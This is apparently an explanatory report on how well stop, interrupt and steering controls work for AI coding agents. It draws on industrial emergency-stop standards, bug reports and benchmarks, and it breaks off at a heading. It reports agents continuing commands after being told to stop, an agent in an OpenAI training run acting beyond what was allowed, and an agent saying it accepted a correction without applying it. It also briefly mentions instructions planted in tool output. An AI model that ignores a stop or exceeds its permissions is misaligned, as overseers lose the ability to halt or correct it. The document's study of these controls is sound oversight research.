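Claude Code shows sent and queued messages in gray until Claude starts responding to them. Users can see that Claude hasn't started on a message, but not when Claude will read it. Unlike OpenClaw's typing indicator, gray text can't be mistaken for a sign that the agent is paying attention.

Users can also press Up from the first line of the input box to move queued messages and commands back into the box for editing. They can then press Esc without starting the next job, although emptying the queue first takes a moment and the agent keeps working in the meantime. Pressing Up retrieves shell commands only when the box is empty and nothing else is queued.

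A user who only wants to know what is going on can type /btw followed by a question. Claude Code sends the question as a separate request, and the model answers from the conversation so far without interrupting the turn. Yue's 6:00 message to her OpenClaw agent was a question of this kind. The model has no tools when it answers a /btw question, so in a case like hers it could explain the deletions but not stop them.

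Stopping a twenty-minute test run in its nineteenth minute wastes nearly all of it, and stopping a package installation halfway can leave a library unusable. Anthropic lists both, along with builds and development servers, among the commands that people commonly put in the background. If the user only wants to add a requirement, it makes sense to let the tests finish while Claude reads the message.

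Moving a command to the background also avoids the usual wait for a tool boundary. Claude Code immediately gives Claude a task ID as the command's result, so the conversation can continue and the user's message can enter. This is better than waiting or stopping when the command is a long test run, but it is the wrong choice for a deletion, which does more harm every second it continues. In that case, the user has to know to press Esc instead.

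The interface could reduce that burden by showing what each key will do at that moment. While tests are running, the label for Ctrl+Enter might be "send and keep the tests running", and while Claude is writing, "stop and send". With two messages in the queue, the label for Esc might be "stop, then send 2 messages". Such labels would make the displays differ wherever the results differ, which is one of the two ways to remove a trap. They would also correct the false belief about Esc for anyone who reads them. The Esc label could still be out of date if the queue changed just before the user pressed the key.

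### Messages that disappeared

Aident AI's *Claude Code Queued Input Disappears?* summarises GitHub reports of queued messages that Claude never received. In report 85603, the user typed a message while Claude was working and pressed Enter. The text left the input box, but the turn ended normally and no new turn began. In another form of the same fault, the message stayed on the screen but never reached Claude. The report covers versions 2.1.220 and 2.1.226 on a Mac, inside tmux, a program that manages several terminal sessions. An earlier report, 20431, describes the same general problem.

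In Andre and Degani's terms, a message that Claude would read and one that it would never read could look the same until the turn ended. Gray text can help with the second form of the fault, since a message that stays gray after Claude finishes hasn't reached it, but it can't help when the text has vanished. A user who queues "don't deploy this yet" and goes to lunch has no reason to suspect that Claude might never read it.

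The guide recommends that users press Esc and wait for Claude to stop before typing an important instruction. They should then check that the message appears in the conversation before Claude does anything irreversible. The person who reported the fault said that this worked. The guide also warns that if a permission dialog is open, Esc closes it instead of interrupting Claude.

Resending a lost message can cause trouble because the new message may release the old one, and the two can arrive together or in the wrong order. If the lost message was "yes, deploy it" and the user has since decided against it, Claude could receive both the approval and the refusal. Aident AI suggests stating that the new message replaces any earlier one.

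Aident AI sells a product that connects agents to other software and advertises it in the same guide. Its account relies on users' reports, and the company does not say how many people lost messages. The main report was still open on 10 August 2026, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed the fault since.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can also lose a message, though more rarely, by taking it back from the queue just as the session moves to the background. The text disappears from the screen unsent, but a copy stays in the command history.

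## Stop buttons on machines and on agents: what a stop has to reach

A stop command can reach the software instantly and still fail, because the agent may have started work that the command doesn't stop. Designers of industrial machinery have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and two international standards describe their solutions. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop, usually a red button on a yellow background. IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three ways of stopping them.

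### What the machinery standards require

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing functions that protect people, such as one that frees a trapped person. A person must be able to trigger it with a single action. The stop then stays in force until someone resets it by hand. The reset must not restart the machine, but only allow a separate command to start it.

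Several of the agent controls described above would fail these requirements. OpenClaw recognised Yue's stop messages only if they matched a list. In Claude Code, Esc may just close a permission dialog, or it may stop the agent and then start it on a queued message. The rule about resetting exists to prevent this kind of surprise on a factory floor. Codex comes closer to the standard because an interrupt leaves it idle even when messages are waiting.

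The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 uses the term "span of control" for the part of the machinery that a particular button stops. On a long production line, one button may stop only one section, and workers need to be able to tell which. Designers must also prevent people from confusing a working button with an inactive one, such as one on an unplugged handheld control.

The three stop categories of IEC 60204-1 carry over to agents as follows:

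| Category | On a machine | On an agent | Main risk for the agent's user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power from the moving parts | Kill every command and subagent, and revoke the agent's passwords and access keys | Half-finished changes |
| 1 | Controlled stop, then removal of power | Let the running action reach a safe point, such as the end of a file move, then do the same | Further harm before the safe point |
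| 2 | Controlled stop with the power left on | End the turn, but leave the session open and the tools available | Anything the stop missed keeps running, and the next message can restart the rest |

An emergency stop must be Category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. Category 0 isn't always safer. A raised load may fall when its motor loses power, and a database may be damaged if someone kills an agent partway through restructuring it. Yue's dash to the Mac mini was a Category 0 stop, but only for the processes on that computer.

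The Esc key is a Category 2 stop at best. That suits everyday use, because a user who interrupts an agent usually wants to give it a new instruction straight away. It becomes a problem when Esc is also the only emergency stop the user knows.

In all three categories, "power" means power to the motors and other moving parts, not to the controller that directs them. An agent's model is comparable to the controller, and its tools to the motors. Stopping the model therefore prevents new actions, but a command that is already deleting files can keep running.

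### Work that a stop can miss

Suppose the agent from the five-folder example splits up the job. It has a subagent delete drafts, starts a background command to delete photos, asks a cloud storage service to erase exports, and begins deleting logs itself. When the user presses the stop key, the harness ends the model's turn and stops the log deletion. The other three deletions continue unless the harness has a separate way to stop each one.

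Anthropic lists a separate Claude Code control, Ctrl+X followed by Ctrl+K, for killing all background subagents in a session. The user has to press the combination twice within three seconds to confirm, which protects hours of work from a stray keystroke. But a user in a panic has to remember Esc for the agent and this combination for its subagents, and then confirm, which an emergency stop on a machine would not require.

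Commands can keep running after a stop because a harness often starts a shell, which then starts the program that does the work. If the harness kills only the shell, the program may continue. The harness can avoid this by killing the process group, a set of related processes that the operating system can signal together.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a stop that failed to reach the running command in Crewroom, a desktop harness Joshi built. Joshi pressed Ctrl+C during a 30-second command in a mode that runs a single job and exits. In all three runs, the harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change. When the harness itself crashed, however, the command stopped too, also in three out of three runs. Three runs of one harness are too few to show how common the fault is. The false record is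 worse than a slow stop, because a user who reads "aborted" has no reason to look for damage.

Whether an operator can stop the request to the cloud service depends on the service. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several agent frameworks, includes A2A, a protocol through which agents give tasks to other agents. An operator can request that a task be cancelled, "but success is not guaranteed", and there is no command to cancel everything, so the operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one. In Claude Code, Esc stops the current tool call, so it presumably doesn't reach the calls to outside services that Anthropic began moving to the background in November.

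Work can also resume after a successful stop. Claude Code has a supervising program that restarts background agents when they crash or stall. If a user ran "claude stop" during a restart, the restart could silently undo the stop. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.199, released on 2 July 2026 according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.199* (2026). The next version, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026) dates to 3 July, fixed a related fault in which a background session stalled, restarted and reran a turn the user had already cancelled with Esc.

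Joshi describes the same hazard in general terms, as a belief rather than a test result. A harness may leave a marker on disk so that it can resume after a crash. If a deliberate stop doesn't clear the marker, the next start continues the work the user stopped. On a machine, the latched button prevents this. Software can do the same by saving the stop and checking for it at every restart.

### When the user can't tell whether anything stopped

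In July 2026, a user of the Cursor editor had an agent start three subagents to explore a large project. The subagents finished, and the main agent used their results. About two hours later, a panel still listed all three as "Starting up", and clicking Stop All did nothing, according to the forum thread *Subagent panel stuck on "Starting up"; Stop All does nothing*. Records on the user's disk showed that every subagent had ended successfully, so the button had nothing to stop and the fault was in the display.

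Another user in the thread described a panel that read "10 Working" on 23 July, and said that only starting a new chat reliably cleared it. Cursor had marked earlier reports of stuck panels as fixed in version 3.2.11, but these two users had versions 3.12.17 and 3.12.30. The thread records no fix for their reports.

No subagent was out of control here, but the first user had to read log files to confirm that. When the Stop All button has no visible effect, a user who hasn't read the logs can't tell whether the subagents finished hours ago or are still changing files. People who learn that the panel is often wrong may also ignore it when it is correct.

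A user of Antigravity, Google's coding program, had the opposite problem, because a command really was running and they couldn't stop it. In *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu describes sending "please stop previous process" during a command and finding no working stop button. The program held the message back with the notice "Executor has not processed the previous input yet". The user could at least see from this notice, as they couldn't from a typing indicator, that the request to stop had not gone through.

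A reply in the forum advised restarting the application to kill everything it was running, or waiting for a timeout, which is 30 seconds by default. The post is undated, and no fix appears in the thread. Restarting the application is an improvised Category 0 stop, and it stops only what the application started on that computer.

### Testing whether a stop is really a stop

Bug reports tend to concern one product at a time. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks that developers use to build agents, and started by writing down what a user would reasonably expect of them:

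- While a run is waiting for approval, none of its protected actions take effect.
- An action that the user rejects never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- After the user sees that a run has stopped, none of its actions take effect.

No framework met all the expectations that applied to it. Each test was a tiny workflow, without a language model, in which a tool wrote one line to a log so Khan could see whether the line appeared before or after the stop.

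To test cancellation, Khan ran a tool on a worker thread, a separate strand of work inside the same program, and cancelled the run while the tool was busy. In all five Python frameworks, the cancellation appeared to succeed, but the tool's line still arrived afterwards. When Khan rewrote the tool to pause regularly and let other work proceed, three of these frameworks cancelled it cleanly; Khan didn't report that test for the other two. In the sixth framework, which runs on JavaScript, even a tool written this way finished after the cancellation.

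The same stop button works or fails depending on how a programmer wrote the tool. Users can't see this difference, which makes it a trap in Andre and Degani's sense, although the hidden state is in the tool rather than in the agent's turn.

The problem remains in later versions. In November, *Airlock* listed a newer release of OpenAI's Agents SDK that still doesn't stop uninterruptible tools, and a newer release of CrewAI that has no stop or cancel function, only limits on time and number of steps.

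The frameworks varied more in how they handled time limits, which suggests that better designs are possible. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't cut off. This is inconvenient for the programmer, but it avoids promising the user a limit that can't be enforced. CrewAI reported that the time had run out only after the late work had finished and taken effect. Khan also tried Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. In Temporal, a tool that regularly reports that it is still running receives a cancellation when it reports, and stops. The same tool without those reports made its change after the run appeared to have ended.

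#### Approval requests that pause only one branch

A stop can also be a pause for approval before a risky action, which five of the six frameworks support. Khan found that in all five, if an agent requests two actions at once and only one needs approval, the other goes ahead while the user is still reading the request. For example, an agent might ask permission to delete photos while it is already deleting logs. A user who rejects the request, hoping to halt everything, is too late to save the logs.

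To check that this was not a quirk of the test cases, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in the framework LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with an approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval. A faster reaction from the approver wouldn't have stopped the 577 actions, because they had finished before the framework handed the approver control.

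It is less clear how often this happens in practice. When Khan gave models ten short tasks, GPT-4o combined the risky call with another call in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. Both are old models, and the other calls in this test were harmless lookups. On a benchmark of realistic customer-service conversations, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't occur. But in 1,200 runs of live models inside unmodified frameworks, the models combined the calls 215 times, and the unprotected action went ahead every time. The flaw therefore takes effect whenever a model combines the calls this way, but that is uncommon in ordinary work.

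### Stopping a whole tree and blocking late writes

An agent can start subagents, which may start their own, so a complete stop has to deal with every branch of the resulting tree. One approach is to cancel each branch and confirm that it has ended. Another is to let leftover work keep running but prevent it from changing anything.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, takes the second approach. It is a separate program that all tools must send their writes through, meaning any changes to the outside world. While a request for approval is open, SoundGate holds the run's writes. It blocks any write the user rejects, and it blocks duplicates if a resumed run repeats a write it has already made. Once someone cancels the run, a tool that can't be interrupted may go on computing for another minute, but SoundGate blocks any further writes from the run.

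In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every violation measured on the six frameworks, added about a millisecond per write and refused no legitimate writes in the customer-service conversations. The guarantee holds only if every write goes through the gate. Khan shows how to force network traffic through it, but an ordinary shell command deletes local folders directly, so a developer would have to route those deletions through the gate separately. The gate also can't recall a write it has already let through. If the user cancels just after the gate lets through a request to erase an entire folder, the request will still erase the folder.

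Hema Raju Barri and Chandana Charitha Peddinti combine both approaches in a workshop paper. As summarised in AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026), their procedure has five steps:

1. Revoke the permission of the whole tree.
2. Cancel the agent at the top.
3. Cancel its subagents.
4. Block late writes to storage.
5. Collect evidence that everything has ended.

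Revoking permission before cancelling any subagents presumably keeps them from starting new ones while the cancellation is being passed down. The evidence in the last step would have settled the question that Cursor's panel left open, because the interface could show a branch as ended only after getting a receipt from it.

AI in Testing Daily also recommends a test that any developer can run. The developer starts a job whose write takes three seconds, cancels it after one second, then watches the database and the process list for four more seconds. The test passes if nothing was written and none of the job's processes is still running. A server reply confirming the cancellation doesn't count. This test would have exposed the fault in Crewroom.

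Joshi adds requirements that neither killing processes nor blocking writes would meet. A stop should withdraw open approval requests, because otherwise a user who clicks "Allow" on an old request may start a step after the stop. The harness should also tell the model accurately what happened. If a stop closes an approval request and the harness reports that the user refused, the model may conclude that the user objects to the action itself, when the user only wanted a pause. Joshi therefore suggests different wordings for actions the user refused, actions that never started, and actions that started but didn't finish. These wordings would also help a user who later asks the agent what it deleted before the stop.

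### How delay turns into damage

However well a stop works, the agent keeps acting until the stop takes hold. A rough estimate of the damage is

harm = *r* × (*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>signal</sub> + *t*<sub>deliver</sub> + *t*<sub>finish</sub>)

where *r* is the number of harmful actions per unit of time. The four delays are the time it takes the user to notice the problem, to give the stop command, for the command to reach something that can act on it, and for the running work to end.

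Assume an agent that wrongly deletes 30 emails a minute, with ten minutes of its turn still to go when the user's message is sent. All the numbers in the table are assumed for illustration:

| Situation | Notice | Signal | Deliver | Finish | Total | Emails deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, presses a stop key | 20 s | 4 s | 0 s | 2 s | 26 s | 13 |
| Watching, sends a message that steers | 20 s | 10 s | 20 s | 0 s | 50 s | 25 |
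| Watching, sends a message that queues | 20 s | 10 s | 600 s | 0 s | 630 s | 315 |
| Away for half an hour, then presses a stop key | 1,800 s | 4 s | 0 s | 2 s | 1,806 s | 903 |

When the user is watching, the biggest avoidable loss comes from how the stop is delivered, with either 25 or 315 emails lost depending on the interface's mode. If the user is away, even a perfect stop key would save only a couple of emails out of 903. The only useful improvements then are an alert that brings the user back sooner or a limit that halts the agent without them.

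With several agents, each has its own rate and its own delay, and the total loss is the sum across all of them. Suppose five subagents each delete six emails a minute, which again makes 30. If the stop key reaches all five after 26 seconds, the loss is the same 13 emails. If it misses one, and that one runs for half an hour in total, the loss is about 190 emails, 180 of them deleted by the subagent it missed.

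The estimate assumes that all actions are equally harmful and that the agent acts at a steady rate. That is reasonable for email but wrong for an agent that makes one catastrophic change, such as erasing a database with a single command. Only a check before the command would help then, because there is no second action for a stop to prevent. By the same formula, an agent that works ten times as fast does ten times the damage in the same 26 seconds, so a delay that was acceptable with one generation of agents may not be with the next.

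### Two and a half hours, and 35 seconds

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 gives real values for some of these delays. An agent in a training run did something it was not supposed to do. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the activity began and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

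On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), Control Room marks the job as stopped, and the servers that run the model check the mark and refuse the job's next request for output. This can take up to 35 seconds because those servers keep a temporary copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay.

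This design doesn't rely on the job to stop itself. It also fails safely, since if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. Emergency stops on machines commonly follow the same principle. Pressing the button opens a circuit, so a cut wire also stops the machine.

Comparing two and a half hours directly with 35 seconds would exaggerate the improvement, because the 35 seconds start only after someone or something has decided to intervene. Some of the two and a half hours may have gone into investigating and deciding, which a faster halt doesn't shorten. In September, about 162 minutes passed between the start of the activity and the halt. If Control Room had existed and staff had ordered a stop the moment they acknowledged the alert, the total would have been under 16 minutes, all but 35 seconds of it spent noticing the problem.

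Control Room acts on the model, the equivalent of a machine's controller. It prevents an agent from choosing another action, but refusing the agent's next request doesn't by itself end a command that is already running or recall a message already sent to another service. According to 凤凰网, it covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models and is being extended to other research. It is not a stop button for people who use Codex on their own computers.

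### What EU law asks of a stop function

US legislative proposals for stopping AI mostly concern whole models. Stan reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system slowed down or shut down. The EU's requirement is closer to the stop button on a machine, because it concerns the person who supervises a particular system.

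Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article also covers noticing problems, since overseers must be able to monitor the system well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected behavior, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

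These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An agent that edits code or sorts a private inbox usually falls outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 would not have given Yue a better stop button even if it had been in force.

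Article 14's wording fits a Category 1 stop best, since halting in a safe state may require the system to finish or reverse what it is doing before it loses access to its tools. But the article sets no time limit and doesn't specify whether a halt must include subagents, background commands and requests to other services. A recruiter who presses stop while an agent is sending rejections would reasonably expect the rejections to end. If a subagent keeps sending them, the provider would find it hard to argue that the system has halted.

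## InterruptBench: whether agents act on a correction they have received

A correction that reaches the model promptly helps only if the model acts on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Henry Peng Zou and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether agents do this. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, sends an agent a new message in the middle of a web task and checks whether the agent ends up doing what the user now wants.

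### Tasks that change halfway

The tasks come from WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 jobs on working copies of five websites: a forum, a code repository, a map, an online shop and a shop's administration pages. A program checks the result of each job. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote every task in three ways, so that the first request was lacking in some respect and a later message put it right. Suppose the original task was to count the orders a shop cancelled in March:

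| Type | First request | Message during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "How many orders did we cancel?" | "I only need March" |
| Revision | "How many orders did we cancel in May?" | "Sorry, I meant March" |
| Retraction | "How many orders over $50 did we cancel in March?" | "Count the small ones too" |

The first request and the message together always mean the same as the original task, so the right answer stays the same. The researchers also checked by hand that each message was needed to get that answer.

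To place the message, InterruptBench ran the agent on the first request alone and counted its actions. It then replayed the run up to a fixed point, by default 60% of the way through, inserted the message and let the agent continue. If the first run took ten actions, the message came after the sixth. The website stayed as the agent had left it.

The main measure is the success curve SR(*k*), the share of tasks that the agent completes within *k* actions after the message:

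SR(*k*) = (1/*N*) × Σ I[τ<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *k*]

*N* is the number of tasks, and τ<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of actions the agent needs after the message to complete task *i*. The term I[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. Suppose an agent completes four of five tasks, after 3, 6, 9 and 18 actions. Then SR(5) is 20%, SR(10) is 60% and SR(30) is 80%. Another agent might complete nothing in the first ten actions and still reach 80% by the thirtieth, so a single final score would not distinguish the two.

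### How often the agents succeeded

Zou and colleagues tested three Claude models and three open-weight models. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of tasks completed when the agent received the message, and the number after the slash is the percentage when it never did. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts of successful and failed runs.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
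|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 / 13 | 54 / 2 | 52 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 / 13 | 41 / 4 | 39 / 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 / 8 | 37 / 5 | 38 / 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 / 12 | 26 / 2 | 30 / 16 |
| Qwen3 | 27 / 8 | 26 / 1 | 28 / 20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 / 8 | 18 / 2 | 19 / 13 |

(The paper's own reading of the curve puts Mistral slightly higher on additions, at about 23%.)

Revision is the clearest of the three tests. Without the message, agents almost never got the right answer, so nearly every success means the agent acted on the correction. Retraction is the weakest test, because Opus completed 30% of those tasks without being told that a condition no longer applied. Many of the retraction messages were evidently less essential than the researchers intended and mainly saved effort. Opus needed about 12 actions with the message and about 20 without it.

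Opus succeeded on 54% of tasks when it received the message and 2% when the message was withheld, so the message usually helped. The remaining failures could reflect trouble with the correction, trouble with the website or both, because the paper has no runs in which the agent gets the complete request at the start. The failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often Opus ignores corrections. All six models date from 2025, and newer generations, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.2, have appeared since.

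Most of the improvement came quickly. On additions, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks ten actions after the message and about 55% after thirty. Sonnet went from roughly 40% to 44%. An agent that hasn't finished within ten actions of a correction probably won't finish at all, so the user might as well step in again.

On additions, the agents also wrote more text. Haiku's output rose from about 3,900 to 5,600 tokens per task (a token is a word or part of one), and Opus's rose by 8%. The number of actions hardly changed, which suggests that the extra text was mostly thinking about the message. The increase was usually largest on tasks that the agent failed both with and without the message. On revisions and retractions, the agents often wrote less, because the message kept them from searching for the wrong thing.

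One example in the paper shows how an agent can read a correction without applying it. A user wants to compare walking and driving times to a university. The agent has already filled in a starting point and requested directions when the user adds that the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message with a reply such as "Sure, starting from Randyland," but it leaves the old address in the "From" field and reports times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it may send the same reply, but it also changes the address and requests new directions before answering.

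### Several messages, and late ones

In another experiment, Zou and colleagues split the missing information among up to three messages and mixed the three types:

| Model | No message | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 15% | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 19% | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3 | 4% | 12% | 19% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
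| Mistral Large 3 | 3% | 12% | 13% | 14% |

Agents succeeded more often after receiving more messages, but largely because each message contained information they needed to complete the task. This doesn't mean that users should interrupt more often. On the same underlying tasks, Opus reached 55% success when a single message completed the request and 42% when it took three, so corrections sent in instalments may be harder to combine. DeepSeek's successes fell from 35 tasks to 34 after the third message, which is far too small a drop to support the paper's interpretation that later messages can interfere with earlier ones.

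The researchers also tried sending the message 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through the original run. Opus completed 47%, 56%, 55% and 57% of the tasks, and Sonnet 47%, 44%, 41% and 42%. Sonnet's decline was eight tasks out of 165 and could be chance. The paper concludes that large models cope well with late messages while smaller ones get worse, but the evidence for the smaller models is unreliable. Haiku and DeepSeek have identical results on all five websites at three of the four positions, and Mistral's results at 80% are identical to Qwen's, which points to a copying error.

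Opus's results do not show that late corrections are harmless, because the messages in InterruptBench, by design, do not invalidate the agent's earlier progress. An agent that has searched for the wrong month can search again, but in the five-folder example, a correction at 80% arrives after the photos are gone.

### What the success curve doesn't measure

Every message in InterruptBench reaches the model immediately, between two actions, so the benchmark doesn't test the delivery problems in Codex, OpenClaw and Claude Code. No message tells the agent to stop. Even a retraction only removes a condition and leaves the task in place. A model wrote the messages and no person took part, whereas a real user might have repeated a correction that seemed to have no effect, or given up and pressed Escape.

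SR(*k*) also counts actions until the task is complete, not until the agent changes course. After a user says "leave photos alone", the agent's next action matters most. If the final check overlooked the photos, an agent that deleted them and then finished the rest of the job perfectly would still score well on speed.

*AgentChangeBench* (2025) separates these stages for goals that change between turns of a conversation. It separately counts the turns an agent takes to acknowledge the new goal, to use a relevant tool and to achieve the goal. In one example, a user asks to do something else first, but the agent keeps listing bank transactions and takes two turns to respond to the request. On one set of airline tasks, Gemini recovered from only 48.6% of the changes, even though recovery doesn't require achieving the new goal. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) also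 sends new requirements and bug reports between requests. Both benchmarks are closer to queueing than to steering, because the agent has handed back control before the change arrives.

### Interrupting a model in mid-thought

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, sometimes for several minutes. An ordinary steering message waits until the model has finished and its tool calls have run. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Tsung-Han Wu and colleagues tested what happens when text arrives during the reasoning instead. They let a model solve a mathematics or programming problem without interruption and measured the length of its reasoning. Then they cut the reasoning off at points from 10% to 90% of that length and inserted some text. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, all small models from 2025 with published weights.

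Some interruptions ended the model's reasoning and required it to answer. Accuracy was generally higher the longer the model had been allowed to think. But when interrupted early on hard problems, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they kept reasoning in code comments. The researchers call this reasoning leakage.

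Other interruptions were only requests for the model to hurry up. These did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones Qwen3 and GPT-OSS sometimes stopped thinking almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

The interruptions most like a user's correction changed the problem itself. In one, the user explains that a jury's scores run from 1 to *y*, whereas the original problem started them at 0. Accuracy dropped by up to 60% when such an update came late in the reasoning. When the update came 30% of the way through the reasoning, roughly 80% of the failures involved what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questions whether the update is right and returns to the original problem, even though the initial instructions had said that updates might come.

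The researchers inserted the update into the model's own reasoning, where a sentence attributed to the user looks out of place, and this probably contributed to the doubt. When they added a short statement in the model's voice saying it had verified that the update came from the user, the loss disappeared on the two easier mathematics sets and shrank on the harder problems. Sending the update as a proper user message worked better than the bare insertion but slightly worse than the insertion with the added statement.

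With the added statement, models usually needed less reasoning to incorporate the update than to start again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% of its original reasoning, however late the change came. Steering a model while it is reasoning can therefore save most of the work that an interrupt would discard, provided the model accepts the correction.

In 2025 the researchers couldn't run the full test on closed models because the companies' interfaces didn't let anyone intervene in the reasoning. OpenAI has since given GPT-6 mid-turn steering, which lets developers send a correction or a changed requirement while the model is working.

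### When the message says stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested instructions to stop, which InterruptBench leaves out. An agent logged in to a server to report its disk space, memory and load. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. The notice came either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

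GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs and issued about 2.5 more commands on average. They mentioned the notice in all 20 runs where it appeared in the conversation and in none of the 20 where it appeared in the output. When they did mention it, they tended to finish the check and write the report before saying that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stopped in 16 of 20 runs on the same server, even with the notice in the command output. In a simulated task with six models, Gemini stopped in every run, while the other five, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100 runs combined.

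That last figure is weak evidence of how Claude Sonnet 5 would treat a user who types "stop", because the notice again came inside a tool's output. Attackers can plant instructions in a web page or a file, so a well-designed agent should be wary of orders it finds there. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could send the same notice to manipulate an agent. The 20 runs with the notice in the conversation are better evidence, but they cover two old models. The remaining commands in those runs also only read information, so finishing the job did no harm, and the runs didn't test whether an agent is willing to be stopped when something is at stake.

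In the same simulated task, a harness that watched for the notice and ended the loop itself stopped all six models in 120 of 120 runs. Munirathinam points out that this result was almost guaranteed by the harness's design. If a message clearly means "stop", designers have no reason to leave the decision to the model.

### What "not that one" means

Many messages are unclear. In the five-folder example, the agent is deleting the drafts folder at second 60 when the user types "Not that folder". By the time the message reaches the model at second 75, drafts is gone and photos is next, so "that folder" could mean either one.

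| How the model takes the message | What the agent does | What a wrong guess costs |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Leaves out photos and deletes exports | Exports, if the user wanted everything to stop |
| Undo | Looks for a way to restore drafts, then deletes photos and exports | Both folders, if the user wanted to keep them |
| Pause | Deletes nothing more and asks which folder the user meant | The time it takes to answer |

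The delay creates part of the ambiguity. When the user types "that folder" at second 60, it clearly refers to the one they are looking at. By the time the model reads the message at second 75, another folder is next, and it is no longer clear which one the user meant.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of coding agents from recorded sessions, deals with a similar problem when it classifies what people write. The model that decides whether a message pushes back against the agent's work is told to judge from the text and from "what the agent had just done". A harness already has this information and could pass it to a working agent by adding a note to each steered message, such as "sent while drafts was being deleted".

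A correction can also require the agent to stop part of its work and continue the rest. In an example from *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), a coding agent is changing an API, the interface through which other programs use the code, when the user asks it to keep the API and change only the code behind it. The old plan is obsolete, but what the agent has read about the code is still useful. The agent may go on changing the API if it treats the message as an addition to the task, and it wastes what it has read if it starts over. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends writing "no need to restart" in a steering message because the agent may otherwise discard finished work.

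OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* advises people to state the scope of a change, what it replaces and what still applies. In the folder example, a person could write "For the rest of this job, don't delete photos. Still delete exports." This is good advice for someone who has time to write out a new requirement, but someone who has just watched the wrong folder disappear is more likely to type only a few words.

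Whether the agent pauses or carries on then depends on its standing instructions. The same OpenAI guide suggests telling the model to go ahead if the user's intent is clear and the next step is reversible, but to ask before anything irreversible. Under that rule, the agent would pause at second 75. Other instructions make it more likely to carry on. A copy of OpenAI's prompt for Codex, published by Tech Dev Notes, tells the agent to finish the job "unless the user explicitly pauses or redirects you", and "Not that folder" does neither explicitly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers developers a prompt with a "bias towards action", but it makes an exception for clearly destructive or irreversible steps, which would cover the deletion that comes next here.

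Agents could also make corrections easier to phrase. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that current coding agents give users little support for steering, and that agents should point out when the work could go another way. Before each deletion, an agent could list the folders still to come. A user who reads "next: photos, then exports" can write "not photos", which means the same at second 75 as at second 60.

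## How often people step in: usage data from Claude Code

InterruptBench sent its messages automatically, but real users have to notice a problem themselves and choose a control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code users stepped in during late 2025 and early 2026.

### What Anthropic counted

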